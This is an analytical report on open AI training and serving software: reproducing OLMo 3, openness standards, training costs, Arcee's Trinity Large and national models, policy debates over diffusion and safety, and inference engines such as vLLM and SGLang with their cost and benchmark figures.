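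Deterministic settings are more useful for short tests than for whole runs. A short test can catch a programming mistake within a few steps. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes how the lab's engineers maintain a version of TorchTitan for a different type of GPU. Each time they bring in changes from the main version, they first run a short deterministic test, in which the loss, gradient size and peak memory must match the earlier values exactly. PyTorch's engineers ran a similar check on one of TorchTitan's August redesigns and confirmed that it gave bit-identical results under several kinds of parallelism.

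Changes in the data can also prevent an exact rerun. Argonne's engineers warn that collecting web pages again produces a different dataset, because pages change or disappear. Ai2 avoids this problem by distributing the text itself. However, Ettinger and colleagues describe the published training mixes as reconstructions of what the runs sampled. The mixes include every token the models saw, but they are less suited to a bit-for-bit rerun than the original files in their original order.

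An outside team could reasonably claim to have reproduced Ai2's scores if it came within a point or two of them. An exact match would add little, because Ai2's own results vary by similar amounts. Ai2 midtrained the 32B model twice, with the text in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights. The gains it reports for the average imply that the two runs differed by 1.3 points on mathematics overall and about 3 points on one of the tests. The published scores for the 32B base model also vary slightly, with 66.5 on the coding test HumanEval in the announcement and 65.8 in the paper.

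### What the definitions of openness require

The two best-known standards for open AI both cover training code but differ on data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code and settings for data processing. They need not release the data, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

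The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation supports, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the weights and documentation but no training code. The middle class adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. The highest also requires the datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's release includes nearly everything required for the highest class.

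The OLMo 3 example supports the stricter standard, which requires all the training data, for checking results, because a loss curve depends on the exact text. If Zhang had trained on an equivalent dataset built from a description, the curve would have differed from Ai2's, and nobody could have told whether the data or the framework caused the difference. The Open Source Initiative does not require all the data because developers often cannot legally share medical records or copyrighted text. Requiring it would exclude models trained on such material, however open their developers were about everything else.

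Both standards specify what a developer must release, without requiring that anyone has repeated the training. A model can therefore qualify even if its code does not produce the published result.

### Who can afford a rerun

A common objection to releasing this code is that few people can use it. Ai2 spent 56 days on its first 32B reasoning model, with 1,024 H100s reserved for the project, and puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour per H100. Anyone with that much money would probably prefer to train a new model. The table estimates the cost of smaller jobs at the same hourly price, using Ai2's reported speeds.

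| Job | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 32B project | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| Pretraining the 7B model | 214,000 | $430,000 |
| Zhang's partial repeat | 49,000 | $98,000 |
| Midtraining the 7B model from Ai2's checkpoint | 3,300 | $6,500 |
| Testing one dataset on 10 billion tokens | 330 | $650 |

The objection holds for the top of the table but not for the bottom. With the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, a university group could repeat midtraining for less than a fiftieth of the cost of pretraining. Choices at this stage have large effects. In Ai2's tests, a model midtrained on a mix without mathematics or code scored 27.5 on mathematics, while one midtrained on a mix with extra amounts of both scored 60.8. Ai2 itself tests most new datasets at the scale in the last row. It trains on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of ordinary web text, then compares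 the result with training on web text alone.

Some of the data experiments need even less compute. Training one of the 30-million-parameter models that Ai2 used to choose its data mix takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even at 10 per cent MFU, one H100 would finish in about an hour and a half.

Ai2 has since released models for people with this kind of budget. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. One server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs can pretrain the smallest model in about a day. The largest takes 16 such servers about a week. A researcher can start from any checkpoint, change the recipe and compare the result with the original run.

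Many studies do not require training a model from scratch. For example, a researcher tracing a model's answer to its source mostly needs the training data and a way to search it. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text.

Small experiments can mislead, however. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models do no better than guessing on some tests, so Ai2 had to judge them by the probability they assigned to the right answer. Some settings also change unexpectedly with size. The 32B model used a higher learning rate than the 7B model, although larger models usually need a lower one.

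Some evidence suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones. Ai2 developed the OLMo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32B model. A trend fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. But the Olmicro models cover only a tenfold range of sizes, and Beam has about 186 times as many parameters as the largest of them. A researcher with one server can check many of Ai2's choices about data, but not whether a training framework stays reliable on thousands of GPUs.

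## Trinity Large and national models: newcomers training with open code

In July 2025 Arcee AI, an American start-up, released the first model it had pretrained itself, with 4.5 billion parameters. Until then it had mostly adapted other companies' open models for its customers, and 64 H100s were enough for that work. About six months later it released Trinity Large, an MoE model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 GPUs with a modified copy of TorchTitan. Arcee is a good place to look for evidence that open code lets newcomers with enough chips train frontier-class models.

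Arcee had a commercial reason to try. Shortly before the release, its founder, Mark McQuade, said in the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that many American customers would not use Chinese models, and by then most of the best open models were Chinese. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* adds that customers' compliance officers wanted to know what data a model had been trained on, which Arcee could not tell them for models built by other companies.

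### Thirty-three days on 2,048 GPUs

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a very sparse model. Its router sends each token to only 4 of 256 experts, so each token uses 13 billion parameters. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 40 per cent of what Beam needed. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days on Nvidia's new B300 chips and would have taken two or three months on the previous generation.

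That comes to 1.6 million GPU-hours, at an average of about 230 teraFLOP/s per GPU. If the B300 has the same 16-bit peak as Beam's chips, Arcee used about 10 per cent of it. Beam used 13 per cent, also counting every day of the run. Arcee's true speed was higher if the 33 days include failed starts, but the borrowed framework did not make its run efficient.

Much of the software came from outside Arcee. TorchTitan supplied the training loop and FSDP, which Arcee used to shard each copy of the model across 128 GPUs. Arcee split the experts among the eight GPUs in each server. The optimizer was Muon, which keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two and usually helps a model learn more from the same amount of text. Microsoft had published a version of Muon for large clusters, which Arcee adapted. The kernels for computing the prediction error came from Liger, an open project.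 Arcee's data supplier generated text with Ray and vLLM. According to Nvidia, Arcee later used Nvidia's open NeMo libraries to turn the model into a reasoning model.

Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day, and many people at other companies helped. Seven of the report's authors, including the first two, work for Prime Intellect, which ran the GPU cluster. Another 30 people credited in the report are at DatologyAI, which prepared all the pretraining data. Arcee says the whole effort cost $20 million, including computing, salaries, data and storage for four models over six months. VentureBeat attributes the entire sum to Trinity Large's 33-day run, so its figure for that run must be too high.

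### What Arcee had to work out itself

Atkins called TorchTitan "an excellent base" but said it had needed "a ton of modifications". His team added fine-tuning and improved the code for long texts. It also rewrote part of Muon so that GPUs could update their own experts without first collecting gradients from one another.

The new chips caused problems that no framework could have solved in advance. Early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it. Arcee's engineers did a binary search through the versions to find one that worked well. GPUs also failed intermittently until new firmware arrived, so the engineers kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step.

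The worst problem was in the model itself. Each early attempt looked healthy at first, but after about a trillion tokens the router began sending too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts stopped learning, and so did the model as a whole. At the run's average speed, each attempt would have used about 95,000 GPU-hours to reach that point.

Arcee had been balancing its experts with a published method from DeepSeek. The program adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every step, it raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many, always by the same amount. Arcee's engineers suspected that these fixed steps kept overshooting the right value. They replaced them with

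step = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no step exceeds 0.0005 in either direction. Steps shrink as the load approaches the average: an expert with twice the average load gets a step of −0.00048, and one with a load 10 per cent above it gets −0.0001. The program then smooths successive steps to remove noise.

Arcee introduced this method together with five other changes. It increased the number of ordinary dense layers at the start of the model from three to six, and it gave up 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. Another change, a penalty on extreme outputs, at first did nothing because a bug had set its weight to zero. The run became stable, but Arcee had no time to find out which changes had mattered, so readers of the report cannot tell which ones they need.

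TorchTitan reads documents in order, so a few very long ones can dominate a batch. Arcee added a buffer that holds thousands of documents and fills each sequence from randomly chosen ones. When Arcee switched it on for the last part of training, the gap between the worst and the average prediction error within a batch fell by a factor of 4.2. The data mix changed at the same time, which may explain some of the drop, but the buffer also helped in a small separate experiment.

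Arcee's 13 people would probably have missed their date if they had first had to write a framework, but without TorchTitan they could still have used Megatron-LM. Once several good frameworks are public, releasing or withholding another one makes much less difference.

### Models with public backing

Public institutions have trained models with the same frameworks. BigScience's BLOOM was an early example, and Apertus is a more recent one. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on Alps, a public research machine built from Nvidia's GH200 chips, which combine a GPU with a CPU.

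| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | September 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 400 billion (13 billion active) |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 384 A100s | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 2,048 B300s |
| Framework | Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed | Megatron-LM | TorchTitan |
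| Pretraining time | 3.5 months | About 3 months | 33 days |
| Roughly comparable model | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | GLM-4.5 (2025) |
| Age of that model | 2 years | 14 months | 6 months |

The table's comparisons favor the newcomers. They mostly cover base models, before fine-tuning, and Apertus trails Llama 3.1 70B on knowledge tests. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was a strong open model but not the best model of its time. Atkins said that an unfinished reasoning version of Trinity Large scored 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google had reported 91.9 for Gemini 3 Pro two months earlier.

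Apertus took nearly five times as much computation to train as Trinity Large, but it performs only as well as an older model. Its framework, Megatron-LM, is at least as capable as TorchTitan, so it can hardly be the reason. Apertus is a dense model, so every token uses all 70 billion parameters. Its developers also respected website owners' objections to AI training and devoted about 40 per cent of the training text to languages other than English, which English tests do not measure. Design and data seem to have mattered far more than the choice of training code.

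*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes other work the team had to do even with Megatron-LM. Alps was a machine for scientific computing, and they had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network before a long training run could succeed. Like Arcee, the Swiss team had experienced help in addition to open code. The paper's co-authors include engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, and *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, also thanks Hugging Face's research team.

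South Korea's sovereign AI programme treats code and weights differently. It supplies selected companies with GPUs and data, and expects them to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud, whose model included a component with trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Using open-source software did not disqualify anyone. LG's K-EXAONE, which passed that round, has 236 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. LG trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, so training took 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Trinity Large required.

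### Who gains when training gets cheaper

All these developers caught up with models that they had recently lacked the resources to build. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why this does not necessarily bring newcomers closer to the leaders, adapting an argument about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

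In their model, a developer spends i dollars on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations h(i) the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

p = f(h(i))

Both h and f improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the biggest budgets also advance, and they reach each new capability before smaller developers do.

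The leaders lose their advantage only if performance approaches a ceiling, as it did years ago in reading handwritten digits. On tasks without a ceiling in sight, Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to persist or widen, because the largest developers increase their spending fastest and keep some of their best methods private.

Infrastructure code can be added to this model through MFU. If h(i) is the number of operations the chips could perform at their peak and u is the MFU, then

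p = f(u × h(i))

A release that raises a newcomer's MFU lets it do more training on the same budget, but a leader whose own code is already as good gains nothing. Published training code should therefore mainly widen access to training large models, whereas cheaper chips help everyone. Leaders do benefit when they adopt outsiders' improvements, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek's communication code.

The effect is limited, however. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, the 1.34-fold speed advantage of ByteDance's MegaScale over public code equals about two and a half months of growth. A developer with no usable framework would be much further behind, since it could not train a large model at all.

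Trinity Large is a clear example of the access effect. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations and reportedly cost up to $100 million. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the model scored 86.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Less than three years later, Arcee's first fine-tuned version of Trinity Large scored 87.2 with less than a seventh of the computation. Some of that progress may be illusory, because MMLU questions have circulated online for years. Most of the rest came from better algorithms and data, including text that Arcee and DatologyAI generated with other models. The framework let Arcee use these methods on 2,048 GPUs.

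BLOOM and Apertus also show the access effect, though more weakly. The performance effect is visible in the models that the newcomers did not match. While Arcee was reaching GPT-4's level on MMLU, Google and OpenAI were using their own better methods, and far more chips, to train models well beyond that level.

### What the open-weight lag measures

People often judge how fast capabilities spread by measuring how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this lag at about three months on average. In 2024, it had estimated roughly a year. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much.

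Neither figure measures the effect of open code. An open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B can owe its quality to private training software. Some developers also train on the answers of closed models, which transfers capability without sharing any infrastructure code. The lag is that of the best open-weight developer, usually a large company with experienced staff, whereas Arcee needed six months to match an open model that was itself behind the leaders. Isolating the effect of code would require comparing similar developers with and without access to it, which nobody has done.

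### The safety case against release

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to appear first in the largest developers' models. Before other developers catch up, companies can fix the software flaws that a new model can find, and governments can prepare defences or decide to restrict the capability. Anything that helps others catch up sooner shortens this period. In fields where attack is much easier than defence, which may include biology, even a long period might not be enough.

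Releasing training code helps people train separate models, over which existing developers have no influence. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who abuse its service, and one that publishes its weights can at least remove dangerous material from the training data first. But someone who trains a separate model can put that material back and leave out the training that teaches models to refuse. Agreements among developers also become harder to reach and enforce as the number of capable developers grows, and nobody can recall copies of the code if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

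New developers do not automatically adopt the safeguards that larger ones have. The evaluation section of Arcee's report covers capability and speed but includes no tests for dangerous capabilities. This omission probably did little harm, since anyone could already download models as capable as Trinity Large. It would matter more if a newcomer's model were close to the frontier.

The usual reply is that code is the least scarce thing a developer needs, and Arcee's experience supports this. Atkins said that securing the 2,048 GPUs took a long time and that the date they would be available determined the rest of the schedule. According to Arcee AI, DatologyAI's synthetic data alone needed clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. Pretraining took up so much of Arcee's time on the cluster that the company described its first release as preliminary, with only light fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.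 Arcee also needed experienced people to fix the unstable router.

But Arcee bought or rented most of these scarce things from Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, and its total bill was $20 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. The reply shows that code is not sufficient, but not that the other requirements would stop a determined and well-funded developer.

But those other requirements are easier to supervise. A government can find out who rents thousands of GPUs for a month, but it has little chance of controlling who copies a public repository. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend overseeing the largest users of computing power and requiring them to test their models, which they think could address the most severe risks for a time. Withholding code would add to this only where there is no good public equivalent, and there are several for ordinary large-scale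 training.

It would also do nothing about dangerous models that need little computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. A single H100 could do that in about three days at 40 per cent MFU. Someone training a specialized biological model of that size doesn't need software that coordinates thousands of chips.

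### When coding agents write the framework

Code may become even less scarce as AI systems get better at writing it. *PithTrain* (2026) presents a framework for training MoE models. Its developers designed the framework for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. It has about 11,000 lines, compared with 38,000 in TorchTitan and 149,000 in Megatron-LM. The developers kept it small by supporting fewer models and chips and writing everything in Python. Each model's code is in one file, so an agent does not have to search through several to find out what a line does. PithTrain also includes written procedures for common jobs, such as checking that a change has not affected the training loss.

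The small framework beat Megatron-LM and TorchTitan in four of five speed tests and came within 5.3 per cent of Megatron-LM in the other. On a 120-billion-parameter model, it processed 312,000 tokens per second on 32 H200s, compared with 209,000 for Megatron-LM. Agents wrote some of its kernels, which the developers checked against slower reference versions before using them.

The developers also gave Claude Code with Opus 4.7 the same 20 tasks on each framework. In the four hardest, it had to add a recently published model design that none of the frameworks supported. The table gives the median time in minutes over three attempts.

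| Design added | Megatron-LM | TorchTitan | PithTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Transformer | 47 | 50 | 38 |
| Dynamic Mixture of Experts | 84 | 141 | 60 |
| Mixture of Block Attention | 62 | 105 | 39 |
| MoE++ | 89 | 71 | 63 |

PithTrain was the fastest every time, as its developers had hoped. But the other two columns matter more for the spread of engineering skill. The agent completed every task on every framework, including the 149,000-line Megatron-LM, and the median attempt never took more than about two and a half hours. A newcomer with such an agent can already adapt the big public frameworks, and using one designed for the purpose adds a smaller advantage.

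Agents also reduce the difference between publishing code and publishing a paper. The tests do not show that an agent could work from a description alone, because each of the four designs came with a public reference implementation. But a good description already helped a lot in recreating simple software. Arcee once restricted the licence of MergeKit, its popular tool for combining models, then restored the original licence because, Atkins explained, a customer's researcher could have recreated the tool in a week. Agents will make this true of more complicated programs, so labs that publish detailed papers but withhold the code will protect less than they used to.

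None of these tests used more than 32 GPUs, so they give little evidence about the failures that appear on thousands. The speed tests also started from trained models, whose routers already spread tokens evenly, so they avoided the problem Arcee nearly failed to solve. An agent could have written Arcee's new balancing formula in minutes, but testing it still required training past the point where earlier attempts had collapsed, which took about 95,000 GPU-hours each time.

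As code becomes easier to write, the chips needed to test it become more valuable, and the largest developers have the most chips. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that if AI systems could do research on algorithms and hardware, the developers with the most computing power could run the most of these systems. In that case, agents would help newcomers write better training software but would help the leading developers even more.

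## vLLM and SGLang: open serving software and the cost of running large models

Arcee trained Trinity Large in 33 days, but a company that offers a model to the public needs chips for as long as people use it. Much of the software that determines how many users each chip can serve is open. The two best-known open inference engines are vLLM, from Berkeley, and SGLang, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities. Both appeared in 2023 and began as attempts to waste less GPU memory.

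### Why memory sets the limit

For each earlier token, the KV cache holds two lists of numbers in every layer, called a key and a value. Its size is easy to calculate:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies this to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. With 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100. The weights need another 140 gigabytes.

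A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. After the model's weights are loaded, there is room for at most 1.5 million tokens of cache, enough for about 760 conversations of 2,000 tokens or 11 of 128,000 tokens.

The speed of memory matters as much as its size. To produce one token for one user, the chips must read all the weights, and they do only about one arithmetic operation per byte read. An H100 could do about 295 in the time it takes to read a byte, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Engines therefore serve many users in one batch, reading the weights once for all of them.

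Each user still has a separate cache, and the chips must read all the caches for every new token. In Llama 3 70B, the caches take longer to read than the weights once the conversations in a batch add up to about 427,000 tokens. Singh finds that compressing the cache barely improves speed below this kind of threshold but helps a great deal above it. Storing the cache in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves its size. With simple compression methods, answer quality falls faster below 4 bits.

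Developers can also design a model to need less cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one short list of numbers. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the same memory can hold about seven times as many tokens.

### PagedAttention and continuous batching

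Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found that only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory in such systems held actual tokens. In one of their set-ups, a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40-gigabyte A100 left room for about 15,700 tokens of cache. Reserving 2,048 tokens for each request would limit the GPU to seven requests at a time, even if all of them ended after 500 tokens.

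Their solution, PagedAttention, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks of, say, 16 tokens and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory because the attention kernel looks up their locations in a table. A request can then waste at most part of one block. A 500-token request uses 32 blocks, so the GPU in the example could hold 30 requests instead of seven.

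Blocks also make it easy for several answers to the same prompt to share one copy of the prompt's cache. The engine counts how many answers use each block and copies a shared block only when generating one of the answers would change it. If memory runs out, vLLM pauses the newest requests and either moves their caches to the server's main memory or recomputes them later.

vLLM combines paging with continuous batching, which an earlier system called Orca had introduced. Suppose four users ask for answers that turn out to be 10, 20, 50 and 400 tokens long. If the engine waits for the whole batch to finish, it runs for 400 steps with four places each, and it uses only 480 of those 1,600 places. With continuous batching, it removes each request as soon as it ends and fills the place with a waiting one at the next step. This works better when memory is flexible enough to hold more requests.

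In tests by its developers, vLLM served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with the same response times. The gains were largest with long texts and large models.

### Reusing what users have in common

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or the conversation so far. A token's cache depends only on that token and those before it, so requests with the same beginning can share that part of the cache. Most engines in 2023 threw the cache away after each answer. *SGLang* (2023) describes an engine that keeps the cache in a tree, where texts with the same beginning share a branch. For each new request, SGLang follows the tree until the text differs and computes only the rest. It serves waiting requests with the longest matches first, and when memory fills up it deletes the ends of branches that nobody has used recently.

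This raised throughput by up to 6.4 times in the developers' tests, where SGLang could reuse between 50 and 99 per cent of prompt tokens. Over a month on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, it reused 52 per cent for one model and 74 per cent for another. The second model's first token arrived 1.7 times as fast on average. But reuse saves work only in prefill, so it brought almost no improvement in conversations with long answers.

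SGLang's developers compared it with an older version of vLLM because the latest version already included part of their method as an experimental option. When engines are open, developers of one can adopt a good idea from the other within months.

Cache reuse stops at the first token that differs. If an AI agent deletes an old search result from the middle of its notes, the engine has to recompute everything after the deletion. *Context Language Models* (2026) tests keeping the cache for the text after the edit, even though it is no longer exactly right. The errors can build up when an agent moves many passages at once. The researchers implemented the method as a patch to SGLang, so they could test it in a working engine without building one.

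### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during decode. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how to do this without changing the large model's output distribution.

The engine accepts a guessed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's estimate divided by the small model's. For example, if the small model gave a word a probability of 60 per cent and the large one gives it 30, the engine keeps it half the time. After a rejection, the engine discards the later guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher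 probability than the small one did. Each possible answer is then exactly as likely as it would be from the large model alone.

If the engine accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses, one pass of the large model produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With five guesses and an 80 per cent acceptance rate, that is 3.7 tokens per pass. In exchange, the large model does 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter Google model two to three times as fast.

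The formula also fits a recent vLLM test of DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's models include a small extra module that guesses the next token. The vLLM team served one user on eight B300s and got 125 tokens per second without guessing and 234 with one guess at a time. The model accepted about 90 per cent of the guesses. At that rate, the formula predicts a speedup of 1.9 times, and the measured speedup was 1.87. With hundreds of users in a batch, the chips have less spare capacity, so wrong guesses start to slow other users' responses.

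### Separating prefill from decode

Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly waits for memory. When both run on the same GPU, one long prompt can interrupt everyone else's answers. An engine can split prompts into pieces and process them between decode steps, but this slows prompt processing and reduces the interruptions without eliminating them.

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead ran the two stages, prefill and decode, on separate GPUs. Its example was a 13-billion-parameter model with short prompts and strict limits on both the wait for the first token and the time between tokens. One A100 doing both stages could handle 1.6 requests per second, while a GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6 and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs can therefore supply one decode GPU, and the three together handle 10 requests per second.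 That is 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU doing both stages. In the most favourable of the paper's full tests, DistServe served 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems.

The prefill GPU has to send its cache to the decode GPU. For a 2,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B, the cache is 655 megabytes, which takes about 13 milliseconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection. Separating prefill from decode therefore suits operators with fast networks and enough traffic to keep both groups of GPUs busy. Both vLLM and SGLang now support it.

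### FlashAttention and Triton

All these engines depend on fast kernels. The best known is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published with its code in 2022. In ordinary attention, a GPU calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to its main memory, and reads them back for the next step. For an 8,192-token prompt, Llama 3 70B calculates 64 sets of 67 million scores in each layer, which take up 8.6 gigabytes. Writing and reading them once in all 80 layers would take an H100 about 0.4 seconds.

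FlashAttention never stores the full table of attention scores. It loads a small block of keys and values into fast memory on the chip, computes their scores, and adds their contribution to a running result. The scores have to be scaled to sum to one, and the scaling depends on all of them, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and total and corrects the earlier result as each new block arrives. The final result matches that of standard attention apart from rounding.

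In one of Dao's tests on an A100, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the GPU did 13 per cent more arithmetic. The main gains are in training and prefill. In decode, there is only one new token to compare with the others, so the table is small and the GPU spends its time reading the cache.

Writing such kernels in CUDA requires detailed knowledge of Nvidia's chips, because the programmer must organize thousands of threads. OpenAI's Triton, an open language first released in full in 2021, makes this easier. The programmer writes Python-like code that works on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler decides how to divide each block among threads and when to move data onto the chip. OpenAI reported that researchers could match the performance of Nvidia's own matrix multiplication code in fewer than 25 lines.

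SGLang's first version used some kernels written in Triton, and PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but it released Triton openly, and its competitors use it every day. Triton also runs on AMD's GPUs, which makes it easier to move a serving engine away from Nvidia, though the fastest kernels for a new chip usually still need tuning for that chip.

### From 2,200 tokens per second to dollars

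In December 2025, the vLLM team reported that its engine could produce 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 GPU when running a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, up from about 1,500 in earlier versions. The tests ran on a cluster of servers linked by InfiniBand at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs.

The engine spread the model's experts over many GPUs. It did not use tensor parallelism to split attention, because every GPU would have had to store the same compressed cache. It also divided each batch in two, so that the GPUs could compute one half while sending the other half's tokens to their experts, and it moved or copied busy experts to even out the load. Much of the communication and matrix arithmetic ran on kernels DeepSeek had published. The team credited the latest gain mainly to splitting the batches and merging small kernels.

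Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* gives the usual way to convert speed into cost:

cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At 2,200 tokens per second, an H200 produces 7.9 million tokens an hour. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, a million tokens cost 38 cents, down from 56 cents at the earlier speed.

This leaves out prefill, the processing of prompts, because the 2,200 figure is decode throughput, according to a later post on the vLLM site by engineers at Meta and Nvidia. The cost of prefill can be estimated from a similar test in May 2025. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the SGLang team, reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, so an input token took about 43 per cent as much GPU time as an output token.

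| Case, at $3 per GPU-hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Earlier vLLM, 1,500 tokens per second | $0.56 |
| vLLM in December 2025, 2,200 tokens per second | $0.38 |
| The same, with prompts as long as the answers | $0.54 |
| The same, with GPUs half busy on average | $1.08 |

Real traffic rises and falls during the day, so the last row may be closer to what a small provider pays. Long conversations raise the cost further, and reused prompts lower it. The provider also needs staff, spare servers and a profit. The headline figure comes without a response time, which matters because an operator can raise throughput by making each user wait longer.

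SGLang's result in May works out to about 2,790 output tokens per second on each H100, an older chip with less memory than the H200, so 2,200 was not a record for open software. SGLang was not necessarily the better engine, since the workloads and acceptable waiting times may have differed.

Claims about serving speed are unusually cheap to check. vLLM's developers point readers who want to repeat their result to llm-d's *Wide Expert Parallelism*, a guide with settings for 32 H200s, half for prefill and half for decode. At $3 per GPU per hour, that cluster costs $96 an hour. The weights are public, so nobody has to train a model first. SGLang's test was itself an attempt to match the performance of DeepSeek's own serving system. Claims about serving speed therefore support the reproducibility reading better than any claim about training on thousands of chips.

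### Who runs the benchmarks

Developers test their own engines under conditions that suit them, so outside tests are useful. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, launched the most extensive series of outside tests, *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), and reruns them as new versions of the engines appear. It later renamed the series InferenceX and added long, multi-turn coding tasks, in which the prompt grows and engines can reuse earlier parts of it.

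SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* calls the series independent and vendor-neutral. The firm runs the tests, and anyone can inspect or rerun its code, but it depends on chip companies for much else. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Nvidia provided access to its latest systems and its engineers helped tune the settings, while dozens of AMD engineers fixed bugs and improved performance on AMD's chips. The results show what each company's experts can get from its hardware, and an ordinary customer may do worse.

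The series reports a curve for each chip because serving each user faster lowers the chip's total output. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 in a 72-GPU rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost disappeared, and the rack cost more per token. The ranking of chips by output or cost therefore depends on the speed each user gets.

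MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, has a different weakness because its results come from the companies that compete in it. Red Hat, which sells software based on vLLM, submitted vLLM results to the 2026 round and reported the top score for one vision model on eight B200 GPUs.

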